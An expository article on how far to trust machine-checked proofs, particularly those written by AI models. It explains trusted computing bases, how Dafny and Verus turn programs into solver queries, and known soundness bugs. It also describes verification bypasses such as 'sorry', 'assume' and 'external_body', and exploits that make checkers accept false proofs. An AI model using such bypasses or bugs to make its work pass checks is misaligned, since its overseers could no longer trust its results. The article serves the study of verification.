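# Trusted computing base size as a criterion for trusting model-generated proofs

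## What a machine-checked proof asks us to trust

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof in a formal language that a computer program has accepted. Mathematicians use such proofs for theorems, and software engineers use them to show that programs behave correctly. Anyone who relies on one also relies on the program that checked it, because a faulty checker can accept a faulty proof. The trusted computing base, or trusted base, is all the software whose failure could make a false statement count as proved. Many computer scientists think a proof deserves more trust when this base is smaller. Their view matters more in practice now that AI models write proofs too long for anyone to read.

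### Programs and their specifications

To verify a program, one first needs a specification: a formal statement of what the program should do. Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), in *QED at Large*, a survey of the field, work through a small case. Their program decides whether a string matches a regular expression, which is a pattern such as a\*b (any number of a's, then one b). The specification is a handful of rules that define matching. The empty string matches the empty pattern, a character matches itself, a string matches r₁ + r₂ if it matches either part, and similar rules cover concatenation and repetition. The program is a separate function, acc, which takes a pattern and a string and returns yes or no. The theorem to prove is then:

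for every pattern r and every string s, acc(r, s) = yes if and only if s matches r.

The proof covers acc on all of the infinitely many possible strings, whereas a tester would try only some. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, gives some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Ringer and colleagues report that researchers using the test generator Csmith found 79 bugs in the GCC compiler and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. However, the specifications and proofs can be long. They made up 87% of CompCert's original 35,000 or so lines, and by 2014 those for one operating-system kernel ran to 480,000 lines.

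Nobody can reliably check a 480,000-line proof by eye, so a program checks it, and then someone has to vouch for that program. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) described this as an infinite regress and proposed ending it by requiring that the last tool in the chain be simple.

The main risk is a soundness bug, a defect that lets a tool accept a false statement as proved. One such bug can be enough to let the tool prove anything, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security firm Trail of Bits (September 2026), describes an example in Lean, a widely used proof assistant (a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs and have the proofs checked). Lean has a function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an extremely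 distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. The paper uses both results to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem from that in a few lines. The theorem is true, but the same method would also have proved its negation.

Lean's editor marked this proof as accepted because of a flaw in compiled code, not in the core checker. A proof's writer can choose to use that code's results, and this choice appears as an extra axiom in the list of the proof's assumptions. Whether the flaw counts as one in Lean itself depends on which software one had agreed to trust.

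### Where the trusted base comes from

The term "trusted computing base" comes from computer security and dates to 1979 or earlier, although Ringer and colleagues credit it to a 1981 paper by John Rushby. Nibaldi (1979), in *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". Nibaldi also argued that designers should keep it small by leaving out every operation not strictly relevant to security, because less complexity means more confidence in what remains.

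Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, described how a small trusted base grows. Designers of secure operating systems wanted to put all security-critical software into one kernel and prove that kernel secure. But a print spooler with the highest security classification can read everybody's files, while the kernel's rules forbid it to delete the less classified ones after printing. So the designers made the spooler a "trusted process" that was allowed to break the rule, and did the same for backup programs and parts of the network interface. Rushby argued that once such exceptions exist, a proof about the kernel is not enough to show that the system is secure, and one has to verify the kernel and the trusted processes together. The compiled code in the Trail of Bits example has much the same role as the spooler, because users accept it as an exception for convenience,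 alongside a small kernel that would have caught the error.

Ringer and colleagues apply the same definition to verified software, with correctness in place of security. To believe a proof about a program, one must trust whatever checked the proof. This base is easily confused with the much larger one needed to believe that the program will behave correctly on a real machine. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the checker's source code is the whole base for a theorem or for the verification of an existing algorithm. Compiling and running verified Lean code adds the Lean compiler, a C++ runtime system and the LLVM code generator. If a tool translated the program into Lean from another language, the base also includes the tool's assumptions, because a bad translation yields a sound proof about the wrong program.

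Every checker depends on hardware and an operating system, so they do little to distinguish one design from another. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, thought them a minor worry because one can rerun a checker on a different machine with a different compiler, and he found it "incredible" that independent platforms would agree on the same wrong answer. Rerunning the checker would not remove a bug in the checker itself.

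### A solver's answer or a kernel's check

Dafny and Verus are SMT-based verifiers. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and a front end turns both into verification conditions, which are logical formulas whose validity implies that the program meets its specification. For instance, the assignment x := y / z produces the condition that z is not zero. An SMT solver such as Z3, a program that decides whether formulas over integers, arrays, functions and the like can be satisfied, then searches for a counterexample. If the solver reports that none exists, the verifier accepts the program. This approach is appealing largely because it saves labour. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* mentions that solvers of this kind run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service, without anyone writing a proof. But the verifier accepts the solver's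 answer without checking it, so the front end and the solver both belong to the trusted base.

In HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, users and their automation may search for a proof by any means, but a statement becomes a theorem only after a small component, the kernel, has checked every logical step. A bug in the search code can therefore make a proof attempt fail, but it does not create a false theorem. According to *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), the motive for this design is that people can always hack more features into a prover until it proves what they want, and such software is hard to trust in full. With a kernel, people need to examine only a small part of the software.

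A stricter standard is the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) says that a proof assistant satisfies this criterion if a small, independent program can check its proofs. Someone who distrusts the result, the author and the proof assistant can then write their own checker, and has to trust only that checker and the logic.

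Experts disagree about which systems meet the de Bruijn criterion. Ringer and colleagues include Isabelle and HOL Light but exclude Dafny and Z3. Paulson (2022), who created Isabelle, takes a narrower view in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*. Isabelle and HOL Light follow a design from the 1970s in which the kernel carries out each step and keeps only the resulting theorem. No record of the proof remains for a second program to check, so Paulson treats the design as an alternative to the criterion. This hardly matters for a proof that one has run on one's own machine, but it matters more when the proof comes from a stranger or a model, because a stored record lets the recipient choose the checker. An SMT-based verifier, as ordinarily used, meets neither reading of the criterion because no small program can confirm the solver's answer.

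### Proofs that nobody reads

Pollack's paper opens with a thought experiment in which someone hands you computer files and tells you they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. You could try to read the proof like a journal article, but it would surely be too long for you to be confident you had understood it. This happened in August 2026. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* puts it at 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library for Lean. Reading that many lines at one per second, day and night, would take five months. A companion report, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, gives about 10.5 million lines excluding generated boilerplate, and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Apart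 from material that Claude adapted from earlier projects, the only Lean that people contributed was one line, the statement of the goal.

Pollack recalls J Moore remarking that, for years, the code of the early prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs. Today the checker is by far the shorter of the two. Ringer and colleagues cite one of under 2,700 lines, built for proofs about machine code.

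Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a community project to formalize the same theorem, had to decide whether to believe Claude's version. According to The Next Web, he compiled the code, ran the standard checking tool over it, and asked an AI agent to pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He then inspected the resulting lines, of which there were about 100. This seems a sensible audit. It mostly tested Lean's verdict, because Buzzard was looking for ways the code might have passed the checker without a valid proof.

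Buzzard also had other grounds for belief. He puts the odds that Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is correct at 99.9%, so the formal version had little doubt left to remove. Most model-written proofs have no trusted human proof behind them. If a model writes a storage system along with a proof that it never loses data, and no one reads the proof, the tool's acceptance is the only evidence for the proof. Research mathematics has moved some way in the same direction. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted in September that mathematicians now use a Lean check to claim a theorem before they have a readable write-up, and that Tristan Buckmaster held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it.

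Because so much depends on the tool's acceptance, we need to know every way to get it without a proof. One way is a soundness bug. An easier way is a verification bypass, a language feature that makes the tool accept a claim without proof. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof, and anyone can declare a new axiom. Dafny has an "assume" statement, and the Dafny reference manual also lists attributes such as {:axiom} and {:verify false}. These features have legitimate uses, since they let programmers postpone difficult proofs and describe outside code that the tool cannot see. The danger is that a bypass can be far from the theorem that depends on it. According to the Lean reference manual, the editor's approval marks appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it depends on uses "sorry". A separate command reveals the missing proof by printing every axiom that the theorem depends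 on. For the Fermat proof, it lists only Lean's three standard axioms.

The same manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. As recently as 2022, Paulson wrote that designing a proof assistant to withstand deliberate cheating "smacks of paranoia".

### What the accepted statement means

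Pollack split the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can answer only the first, because the second requires comparing a formula with what a person had in mind, which is not formal. The Lean developers acknowledge in their manual that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. Dafny has the same limitation, and shrinking the trusted base does not reduce it.

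A proof can be valid even when the specification fails to capture what was intended. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 = 0 by convention. Suppose a model has to verify a banking program and specifies that balance − amount ≥ 0 for every withdrawal, with both quantities as natural numbers. This holds for every balance and amount, including overdrafts. The kernel will correctly accept the proof, but the proof doesn't show whether the program prevents overdrafts.

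A reader still has to read part of a machine-checked proof, but much less than the whole. According to Pollack, the reader needs to read the outstanding assumptions, the statement of the theorem, and the definitions it depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip the lemmas because the checker has checked them. The reader also needs some assurance that the formula on the screen is the one inside the checker, because people read printed notation and the checker works on an internal structure. For Fermat's Last Theorem, all this takes little work. The statement is one line long and uses powers, addition and whole numbers, and Anthropic used a comparison tool to confirm that it matches the version already in Mathlib.

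Specifications for programs are harder to get right than mathematical statements. Paulson observes that mathematicians mostly use existing definitions, while anyone who formalizes a real-world problem has to invent definitions, which never fit the problem exactly. He complains in particular that computer security researchers have often formalized protocols in dubious ways that favour the result they wanted. In their regular-expression example, Ringer and colleagues suggest testing the matching rules on cases with obvious answers (aaab should match a\*b, and ab should not match b\*). They also suggest connecting the program to a theory of regular languages that other people developed separately, since a mistake in the rules is then likely to make a proof fail. Regular languages have had such a theory for decades, but most software has none, so somebody who knows what the program is for has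 to read the specification.

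## How an SMT-based verifier reaches its verdict

Suppose somebody has read a specification and found it right. An SMT-based verifier then has to settle whether the program meets it. It translates the program several times and finally asks a solver one question about a formula. In 2005, Barnett and Leino, in *Weakest-Precondition of Unstructured Programs*, worked through a small example for Spec#, an extension of C# from Microsoft Research. In simplified notation, their method is:

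```
method M(x) returns (r)
  requires 100 <= x
  ensures  r == 0
{
  while 0 < x
    invariant 0 <= x
  { x := x - 1 }
  r := x
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which callers must guarantee. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which must hold when the method returns. The invariant must hold every time execution reaches the top of the loop. When this loop ends, x is at least 0 (by the invariant) and no longer greater than 0, so it equals 0.

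### Cutting the loop

The verifier first rewrites the method in a smaller language with three unusual statements. If E is false, "assert E" makes the run go wrong, while "assume E" makes it block, meaning the verifier ignores the rest of the run. The statement "havoc x" gives x an arbitrary value. A program counts as correct if none of its runs goes wrong.

The precondition becomes an assume at the start, and the postcondition becomes an assert at the end. The loop needs more work, because it can run any number of times and a finite formula can't list every iteration. So the verifier cuts the loop and keeps a single pass through it:

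```
Start:  assume 100 <= x;  assert 0 <= x;  go to Head
Head:   havoc x;  assume 0 <= x;  go to Body or After
Body:   assume 0 < x;  x := x - 1;  assert 0 <= x;  stop
After:  assume !(0 < x);  r := x;  assert r == 0;  stop
```

After the first two statements of Head, x can be any non-negative integer, so one pass through Body covers every possible iteration. The three asserts check that the invariant holds on entry, that the body preserves it, and that the postcondition holds at the end.

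The code that performs this rewriting belongs to the trusted base, and a small mistake in it can make the verifier accept an incorrect program. Suppose it omitted "havoc x". In After, x would still be at least 100 from the precondition, but the next assume requires it to be at most 0. Every run would block there, and the verifier would accept any postcondition, including r == 7. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) points out this danger in Boogie, the tool that does this work for Dafny, where a wrong assume statement can mask errors in the program. The rewriting is also harder than the example suggests, since real loops nest and contain jumps out of the middle.

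### Turning statements into a formula

The verifier next computes weakest preconditions. For a statement S and a condition Q, wp(S, Q) is the condition that must hold before S so that every run of S that doesn't block finishes without an error, in a state where Q holds. Leino (2004), in *Efficient weakest preconditions*, gives these rules:

| Statement | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| x := E | Q, with E in place of x |
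| assert E | E ∧ Q |
| assume E | E ⇒ Q |
| S ; T | wp(S, wp(T, Q)) |
| either S or T | wp(S, Q) ∧ wp(T, Q) |

The verifier applies the weakest-precondition rules backwards from the end of the program. Body ends with an assert and has nothing to prove after it, so Q starts as "true" and the assert turns it into 0 ≤ x. The assignment turns that into 0 ≤ x − 1, and the assume turns it into 0 < x ⇒ 0 ≤ x − 1, which holds for all integers. The rules also explain why a programmer's own assume statement is such a strong way to bypass verification. The weakest precondition of "assume false" is false ⇒ Q, which is true for every Q.

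Used naively, the rules produce enormous formulas. An if statement becomes a choice between two branches, and the rule for a choice copies Q. Ten if statements in a row therefore make 1,024 copies of whatever comes after them. Leino notes that giving Q a short name shrinks the formula but doesn't help much, because the prover may still work through Q once per copy.

The remedy is to remove assignments first. The verifier gives a variable a new version each time it changes, and replaces each assignment with an assumption about the new version. The result is a passive program:

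```
Start:  assume 100 <= x0;  assert 0 <= x0
Head:   assume 0 <= x1
Body:   assume 0 < x1;  assume x2 == x1 - 1;  assert 0 <= x2
After:  assume !(0 < x1);  assume r1 == x1;  assert r1 == 0
```

The havoc has disappeared, because x1 is a fresh variable that nothing has constrained yet. For passive programs, Leino describes a formula whose size grows with the square of the program's size. Barnett and Leino reduced this to linear growth by introducing one true-or-false variable for each block, which is true when every run from that block is correct. If we substitute those variables away, the verification condition for M is:

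100 ≤ x₀ ⇒ (0 ≤ x₀ ∧ (0 ≤ x₁ ⇒ (A ∧ B)))

where A is (0 < x₁ ∧ x₂ = x₁ − 1) ⇒ 0 ≤ x₂, and B is (¬(0 < x₁) ∧ r₁ = x₁) ⇒ r₁ = 0.

A mistake in renaming would also be serious. If the verifier reused x1 where it needed x2, Body would contain "assume x1 == x1 - 1", which no integer satisfies, and the check after it would always succeed. If the loop body were changed to x := x − 5, the faulty verifier would still accept the method, even though an input of 101 counts down to 1 and then to −4, which the method returns. Ruling this out requires showing that no assumption constrains a version that an earlier assumption has already constrained. Parthasarathy and colleagues describe formalizing that argument as the main challenge of this step.

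Almost all this machinery exists to make solving the formulas feasible. A verifier that applied the five rules directly would need far less code, but its formulas would be too large to solve. Boogie has over 30,000 lines of C#, and besides the steps above it propagates constants, removes dead variables and makes other small optimizations. Each of these could introduce a soundness bug.

### The question for the solver

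To learn whether the verification condition is true for all values of its variables, the verifier negates it and asks the solver whether anything satisfies the negation. Each assert gives one way to do so:

- 100 ≤ x₀ and x₀ < 0.
- 0 < x₁, x₂ = x₁ − 1 and x₂ < 0.
- 0 ≤ x₁, x₁ ≤ 0, r₁ = x₁ and r₁ ≠ 0.

No integers satisfy any of these lines, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the verifier accepts the method. If fractions were allowed, the second line could be satisfied by x₁ = ½, which gives x₂ = −½. The verifier therefore also has to describe the program's types correctly. Allowing fractions here would only make it reject a correct program, but describing 64-bit machine integers as unbounded could make it accept claims that fail when a sum overflows.

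Now suppose the programmer leaves out the invariant. The third line loses its first condition, and x₁ = r₁ = −5 satisfies the rest. The solver returns "satisfiable" with these values, and the verifier reports that the postcondition might fail. M never reaches −5. The counterexample arises because the verifier cut the loop, which makes the formula cover more runs than the program has. Such false alarms waste programmers' time, but they don't make a false statement count as proved.

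### From Dafny to Boogie to Z3

Real programs also have arrays, objects, recursion and collections. Dafny first translates these into a Boogie program, written in a language much like the small one above. Boogie then cuts loops, renames variables and computes weakest preconditions, so the two tools form the front end. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (2025) summarizes the result as P ⇒ wp(s, Q), for a method body s with precondition P and postcondition Q. Boogie encodes this formula in first-order logic and usually sends it to Z3. The stakes are considerable, since according to *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, Amazon Web Services rewrote its authorization engine in Dafny, and the engine runs a billion times per second.

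Boogie verifies one procedure at a time, without looking inside any other procedures that it calls. It replaces each call with three steps: it asserts the called procedure's precondition, gives arbitrary values to everything the procedure may change (an operation called havoc), and assumes the postcondition. This keeps formulas small, but a procedure that calls itself with the same arguments could assume its own postcondition and so "prove" any postcondition. Boogie's definition of correctness allows this because a procedure that runs forever never reaches a failing assert.

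Dafny therefore also has to check termination. The programmer supplies a "decreases" expression, a quantity that must get smaller, or Dafny guesses one. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025) describes the check for a subset of the language. The check stores the quantity in a fresh variable at the start of each loop iteration. It then requires a proof that, at the end of the iteration, the quantity is smaller than the stored value and neither is negative. In M, the quantity can be x.

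Recursive calls need a similar check, which can be subtle. Nezamabadi and colleagues use the example of McCarthy's 91 function, which returns n − 10 when n is above 100, and otherwise calls itself on n + 11 and then again on the result. Its specification says that it returns 91 for every n up to 100, and its decreasing quantity is 111 − n. The first call makes this quantity smaller. For the second, the verifier must prove that the first call's result is greater than n, which follows only from the postcondition being proved. Using the postcondition here is valid induction because the first call has a smaller quantity, but it would be circular if the front end omitted the check.

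The assignment rule, which replaces one variable name with an expression, fails when two names refer to the same array. For example, a[0] := 5 may also change b[0]. The front end therefore has to model the heap, the memory that holds arrays and objects, and Dafny requires a "modifies" clause that lists what a method may change. Nezamabadi and colleagues' rule for an array update requires the rest of the program to be correct for every heap in which the chosen element has its new value and the array's other elements and all other existing arrays are unchanged. If a front end wrongly left an array off the list of things that a call may change, later asserts would pass based on the array's old contents.

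The solver also has to learn what Dafny's own types mean. Z3 has no built-in notion of a Dafny sequence, for example, so the front end declares functions such as Length and Drop and adds background axioms about them. One of these says that element j of a sequence without its first n elements is element j + n of the original. Another says that the size of a set is never negative. The full query therefore has the form:

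background axioms ⇒ weakest precondition of the program

An error in the axioms can do more damage than an error in the rule for one kind of statement. For example, an axiom might make the length of Drop(s, n) equal to Length(s) − n for all s and n, without requiring that n be at most the length of s. Dropping one element from the empty sequence would then give a sequence of length −1, contradicting an axiom that lengths are at least 0. Everything follows from contradictory axioms, so every program's verification condition would be valid, even for programs that don't use sequences. The contradiction might go unnoticed for years, because the axioms come with patterns that determine when the solver applies them, and the solver may not combine the two until a program contains terms that match their patterns.

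Boogie's encoding of types adds further axioms. According to Parthasarathy and colleagues, the encoding puts all values in one large collection and uses a function to assign a type to each. It also includes axioms that a function returns a value of its declared type even when its arguments have the wrong types. These axioms are consistent only because every type has at least one value. They also report that no formal proof of the encoding's correctness existed before their work.

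### From Rust to Z3 through Verus

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes how Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns source code into solver queries. The Rust compiler first translates the source into its high-level intermediate representation. Verus translates that into its own language, VIR, and then into AIR, which has statements and assertions and plays roughly the role of Boogie's language. It then renames variables, computes a weakest precondition, and prints the result in SMT-LIB, the standard text format for SMT solvers. Verus accepts a function if the SMT solver Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for each of the function's queries, except that users can send some arithmetic to another program, Singular.

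Verus needs much less reasoning about the heap than Dafny because Rust's type system already restricts sharing. A piece of data may have several references or it may be changeable, but ordinarily not both at once. Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues (2026), in *VerusBelt*, illustrate the benefit with a function that receives a read-only reference x and a changeable reference y:

```
let a = *x;
*y = 20;
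some_other_function();
let b = *x;
assert(a == b);
```

Verus proves the assertion easily because Rust's rules prevent y from referring to the same memory location as x and prevent the other function from changing the number stored there. The proof therefore depends on Rust's type checker, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. If a bug in the type checker let x and y refer to the same location, b would be 20 regardless of a's value, and Verus would still accept the assertion.

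Some data structures have to break Rust's rule. In a doubly linked list, for example, several nodes point to a node that may still change. Verus offers special pointer types for such structures. Each pointer is paired with a permission, an object that exists only in the proof and records what the pointer's target currently holds. A program may read or write through the pointer only if it supplies the permission.

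It is hard to tell by inspection whether such rules are sound. Hance and colleagues tried to extend Verus to general mutable references using a known technique, in which the proof refers to the value that a reference will eventually have. Applied naively, the technique led to what they call a time-travel paradox, because a proof could use the final value to set the current one inconsistently, for instance to one more than the final value. They repaired the rules by restricting where information about the future may flow. They then proved in Rocq that an idealized version of Verus's type system is sound, meaning that a well-typed program whose conditions hold never has undefined behaviour.

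Their proof covers the rules but not the software that applies them. They call the translation from Rust to verification conditions "entirely trusted code". Verus also uses axioms instead of proofs for many standard library types, including Vec (growable arrays) and HashMap. Before compilation, it erases the parts of a program that exist only for the proof. If it wrongly erased an infinite loop in those parts, the compiled program would go on to run code that the verified program never reached.

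Users can enlarge the trusted base further by bypassing verification. According to the Verus guide, marking a function "external_body" makes Verus assume the function's specification without checking its body. If the body doesn't meet that specification, every proof that relies on the specification may be wrong.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is hard to check

The chain ends with the solver's answer. When the answer is "satisfiable", the solver can supply a model, a set of values that makes the formula true, and anyone can check it by substitution. For M without its invariant, it takes a few seconds to confirm that −5 is at most 0 and isn't equal to 0. Models are harder to check when the query contains background axioms about all sequences or all sets, and solvers often answer "unknown" instead. The verifier then treats the proof as having failed, so an "unknown" answer never leads it to accept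 a false statement.

A verdict of "unsatisfiable" covers every possible combination of values. There are infinitely many for M, and even a formula with 100 true-or-false variables has about 10³⁰, so confirming the verdict takes an argument. Z3 in effect constructs one as it simplifies the formula, splits it into cases and rules them out, but by default it reports only the conclusion. As Philipp puts it, "there is nothing to inspect." Some solvers can write out their reasoning as a certificate, but Dafny and Verus don't ordinarily enable this.

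A verifier accepts a program when the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which is harder to check than "satisfiable". A wrong "satisfiable" makes the verifier reject a correct program, which gives the programmer good reason to investigate, but after a wrong "unsatisfiable" the programmer sees a successful proof and moves on. So ordinary use probably reveals the harmless kind of error much more often than the dangerous kind. In Philipp's 20 Rust packages, Verus sent 3,726 queries for 3,282 functions, and a wrong "unsatisfiable" on any of those queries could have made it accept a function that doesn't meet its specification.

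## False programs that SMT-based verifiers have accepted

Bugs in front ends have made SMT-based verifiers accept false programs, and solvers have given wrong "unsatisfiable" answers that could have the same effect. Researchers have found many of these bugs by fuzzing, running a tool on huge numbers of randomly generated inputs. Crashes are easy to detect this way, but detecting a wrong verdict requires the right one for comparison, and a program that could work out the right verdict for every input would itself be a verifier. Fuzzers therefore use only inputs whose correct verdict is easy to determine, which limits the bugs they can find.

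### Random programs with known verdicts

*Testing Dafny (Experience Paper)* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase et al., 2022) describes XDsmith, the first fuzzer for Dafny. XDsmith generates programs with no loops, recursion or input, so each program has only one possible run. It runs the program and records the values that enter and leave each method. If a method received −42 and returned 42, XDsmith adds a precondition that the input equals −42 and a postcondition that the output equals 42. (If the program calls a method twice, XDsmith first gives each call its own copy of the method, because one pair of values wouldn't fit both.) It then adds random assertions about the values that the program printed.

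To test whether Dafny rejects correct programs, XDsmith adds only assertions that were true when the program ran, such as r + 1 ≥ 0 for a result r of 42. To test soundness, it includes at least one that was false, such as r < 0. Each program has only one possible run, so Dafny should accept every program whose assertions were all true and reject every program with a false one.

Irfan and colleagues ran XDsmith for three months on 100 parallel threads, half testing the verifier and half testing the compilers, at about 100,000 programs a day. They found 31 bugs, all of which the Dafny developers confirmed:

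| How the bug came to light | Verifier accepts too much | Verifier rejects too much | Compiler | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with known verdicts | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparing compiled programs | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| By hand | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XDsmith generates programs with deliberately false assertions to expose soundness bugs, but these programs exposed none in Dafny. This is limited evidence that Dafny is sound, because the programs have no loops, recursion or heap updates. They therefore don't test how Dafny cuts loops, checks termination, or applies its rules about which memory a call may change. A small front-end mistake in any of these could make Dafny accept almost anything. In a separate measurement, 100 tests reached less than a third of the verifier's code.

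The three soundness bugs were found in other ways. In one case, Dafny accepted a program that creates an array without giving its length, which the language forbids, and the problem appeared only when the C# version failed to compile. Irfan and colleagues found another bug by hand while writing down Dafny's type rules for XDsmith. Dafny can collect a map's values into a set, whose elements must be comparable for equality. Functions are not comparable, but Dafny allowed the operation even when the map's values were functions. In both examples Dafny accepted a program that its own rules forbid, which is less alarming than accepting a false assertion. By the time of publication, the developers had fixed seven of the 19 compiler bugs and none of the 11 verifier bugs.

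Irfan and colleagues also mention that Pedro Fonseca's group found several soundness bugs in the Dafny verifier by accident. In 2017 the group was testing distributed systems that other researchers had built and verified with Dafny.

### Correct proofs and wrong compiled code

Dafny compiles verified programs into languages such as C#, Java, Go, JavaScript and Python. A compiler bug can make the running program behave differently from the verified one. The proof is still correct, so the compiler is not part of the proof's trusted base.

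XDsmith found a bug that was in every Dafny compiler but not in the verifier. The compilers translated Dafny's superset operator as "subset", so all the compiled programs printed "true" when checking whether {1} is a superset of {1, 2}, which it is not. Comparing the outputs couldn't reveal the bug because they were all the same. It came to light when XDsmith treated the printed value as correct and added a matching assertion, which the verifier rejected.

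*Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) introduced two more fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz. Both generate programs that use more of the Dafny language than XDsmith's do, including loops, and fuzz-d's programs also use classes. Both fuzzers compare the outputs of a program's different compiled versions, and each has another way to determine the correct output. fuzz-d includes its own Dafny interpreter, while DafnyFuzz tracks every variable's value as it writes the program. DafnyFuzz can also write a program in several equivalent forms, for instance by swapping the two sides of an addition, and check whether the results differ.

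The two fuzzers found 24 compiler bugs that XDsmith couldn't have found, of which the developers confirmed 18 and fixed nine. Donaldson and colleagues class nine of the 24 as soundness issues, meaning that the compiled code runs but crashes or computes a wrong result. The Dafny team had labelled five of these as soundness issues, and the researchers classed the other four themselves. In one, a program makes a set that contains a single array and asserts that the set has size 1. The assertion is true, but the Java version prints 2. The verifier didn't accept a false statement in any of the nine soundness issues, because Donaldson and colleagues had switched it off to run more tests.

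They argue that silent errors in compiled code may be even worse than verifier bugs, since neither code review nor verification catches them. That seems right for a company that deploys the compiled program. But the nine bugs are irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether a model has proved its claim, and counting them against Dafny's verifier would make it look worse than the evidence warrants.

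Later fuzzing of Dafny hasn't tested the verifier's verdicts either. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* (Boonriong, Zetzsche and Donaldson, 2025) describes a system that runs fuzz-d on each proposed change to Dafny, again without verification. It found three more compiler bugs. Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026), in *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, looked for inputs that crash verifiers and found none for Dafny, but they weren't looking for soundness bugs. The lack of recent fuzzing results against Dafny's verdicts is therefore weak evidence of how many soundness bugs remain.

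### Soundness fixes in Dafny's release notes

Several of the soundness fixes in the release notes concern a kind of bug that XDsmith couldn't reach, involving specifications that compare two moments in a program's run. In Dafny, old(e) is the value e had at an earlier moment, usually the start of the method, and fresh(x) means that the object x has been created since then. To translate these expressions, the front end has to distinguish two versions of the heap and record which objects exist in each. XDsmith's postconditions only state that a variable equals a particular value, so they never contain either expression.

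According to Dafny's *Releases* (2024), version 4.6.0 fixed a soundness bug in two-state predicates, which are conditions that relate an earlier heap to the current one. An argument should already exist in the earlier heap unless the programmer marks it as new, but Dafny hadn't checked this. A proof could therefore refer to an object's contents in the earlier heap even though the object didn't exist there.

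Dafny 4.7.0 fixed a soundness bug that could occur when a constructor, the method that sets up a new object, used "fresh" in its postcondition. A later release fixed another that involved "old" or "fresh" in the specification of an opaque block, a piece of code for which the verifier uses only the specification when it checks the rest of the method. Both look like encoding errors, in which the front end gives the solver a formula that doesn't match the meaning of the program, so they could have occurred even if the solver answered every query correctly.

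A more dangerous cause is a contradiction in the background axioms. Such contradictions are common or worrying enough that Dafny's issue tracker has a label for inconsistencies in Dafny's logic. The label's description gives the Boogie prelude, the file that holds these axioms, as an example. The prelude is written in Boogie's language, but a mistake in it is a mistake in Dafny, because Boogie assumes the axioms it receives.

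Dafny's *RELEASE NOTES* list a change that illustrates how such an axiom can be false, though the notes don't call it a soundness fix. Dafny stopped generating injectivity axioms for types that a module exports by name only, with the definition hidden. For a type T with a parameter, an injectivity axiom implies that if T⟨A⟩ and T⟨B⟩ are the same type, then so are A and B. This is false if the hidden definition ignores the parameter. For example, if T⟨A⟩ is defined as the integers for every A, then T⟨int⟩ and T⟨bool⟩ are the same type, and the axiom would imply that integers and Booleans are too.

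One can show that axioms are consistent by exhibiting something that satisfies them all. The Dafny developers have built a tool for this. A programmer defines, say, sequences in an ordinary Dafny program and proves lemmas about them, and the tool extracts the lemmas as axioms for the prelude. According to Dafny's notes, the method can be circular. If the program defines sequences in terms of maps, and maps in terms of sequences, the extraction probably guarantees nothing. The method is also circular in a less obvious way, because Dafny checks the lemmas using its existing prelude.

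### Three front-end bugs in Verus

For his work on certifying solver answers, Philipp used a version of Verus from 30 October 2026 that had three soundness bugs he knew of in its front end. Each bug makes Verus accept a false postcondition in an ordinary Rust package that uses no verification bypass.

Two of them are variants of a failure in the positivity check, which restricts how a type can refer to itself. To see why verifiers need this restriction, imagine a type Bad, each of whose values contains a function from Bad to true or false. Define g(b) as the opposite of what b's own function returns when applied to b. Since g is a function from Bad to true or false, some value w of type Bad contains g. Then

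g(w) = not g(w),

which is a contradiction. A termination check doesn't help, because g never calls itself by name. Verifiers therefore forbid a type from containing functions that take the type itself as input.

Verus has such a positivity check, but in this version a type could evade it by referring to itself through a trait's associated type. A trait is Rust's version of an interface, and each implementation of the trait supplies the associated type. The cycle in the type's definition appears only after substituting what the implementation supplies, and the check missed it.

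The third bug is in a Verus tactic that proves claims by computation. The tactic doesn't properly compare shift expressions (operations that move the bits of a number left or right), so it treats two different ones as equal. Someone can use this bug to prove that two unequal numbers are equal.

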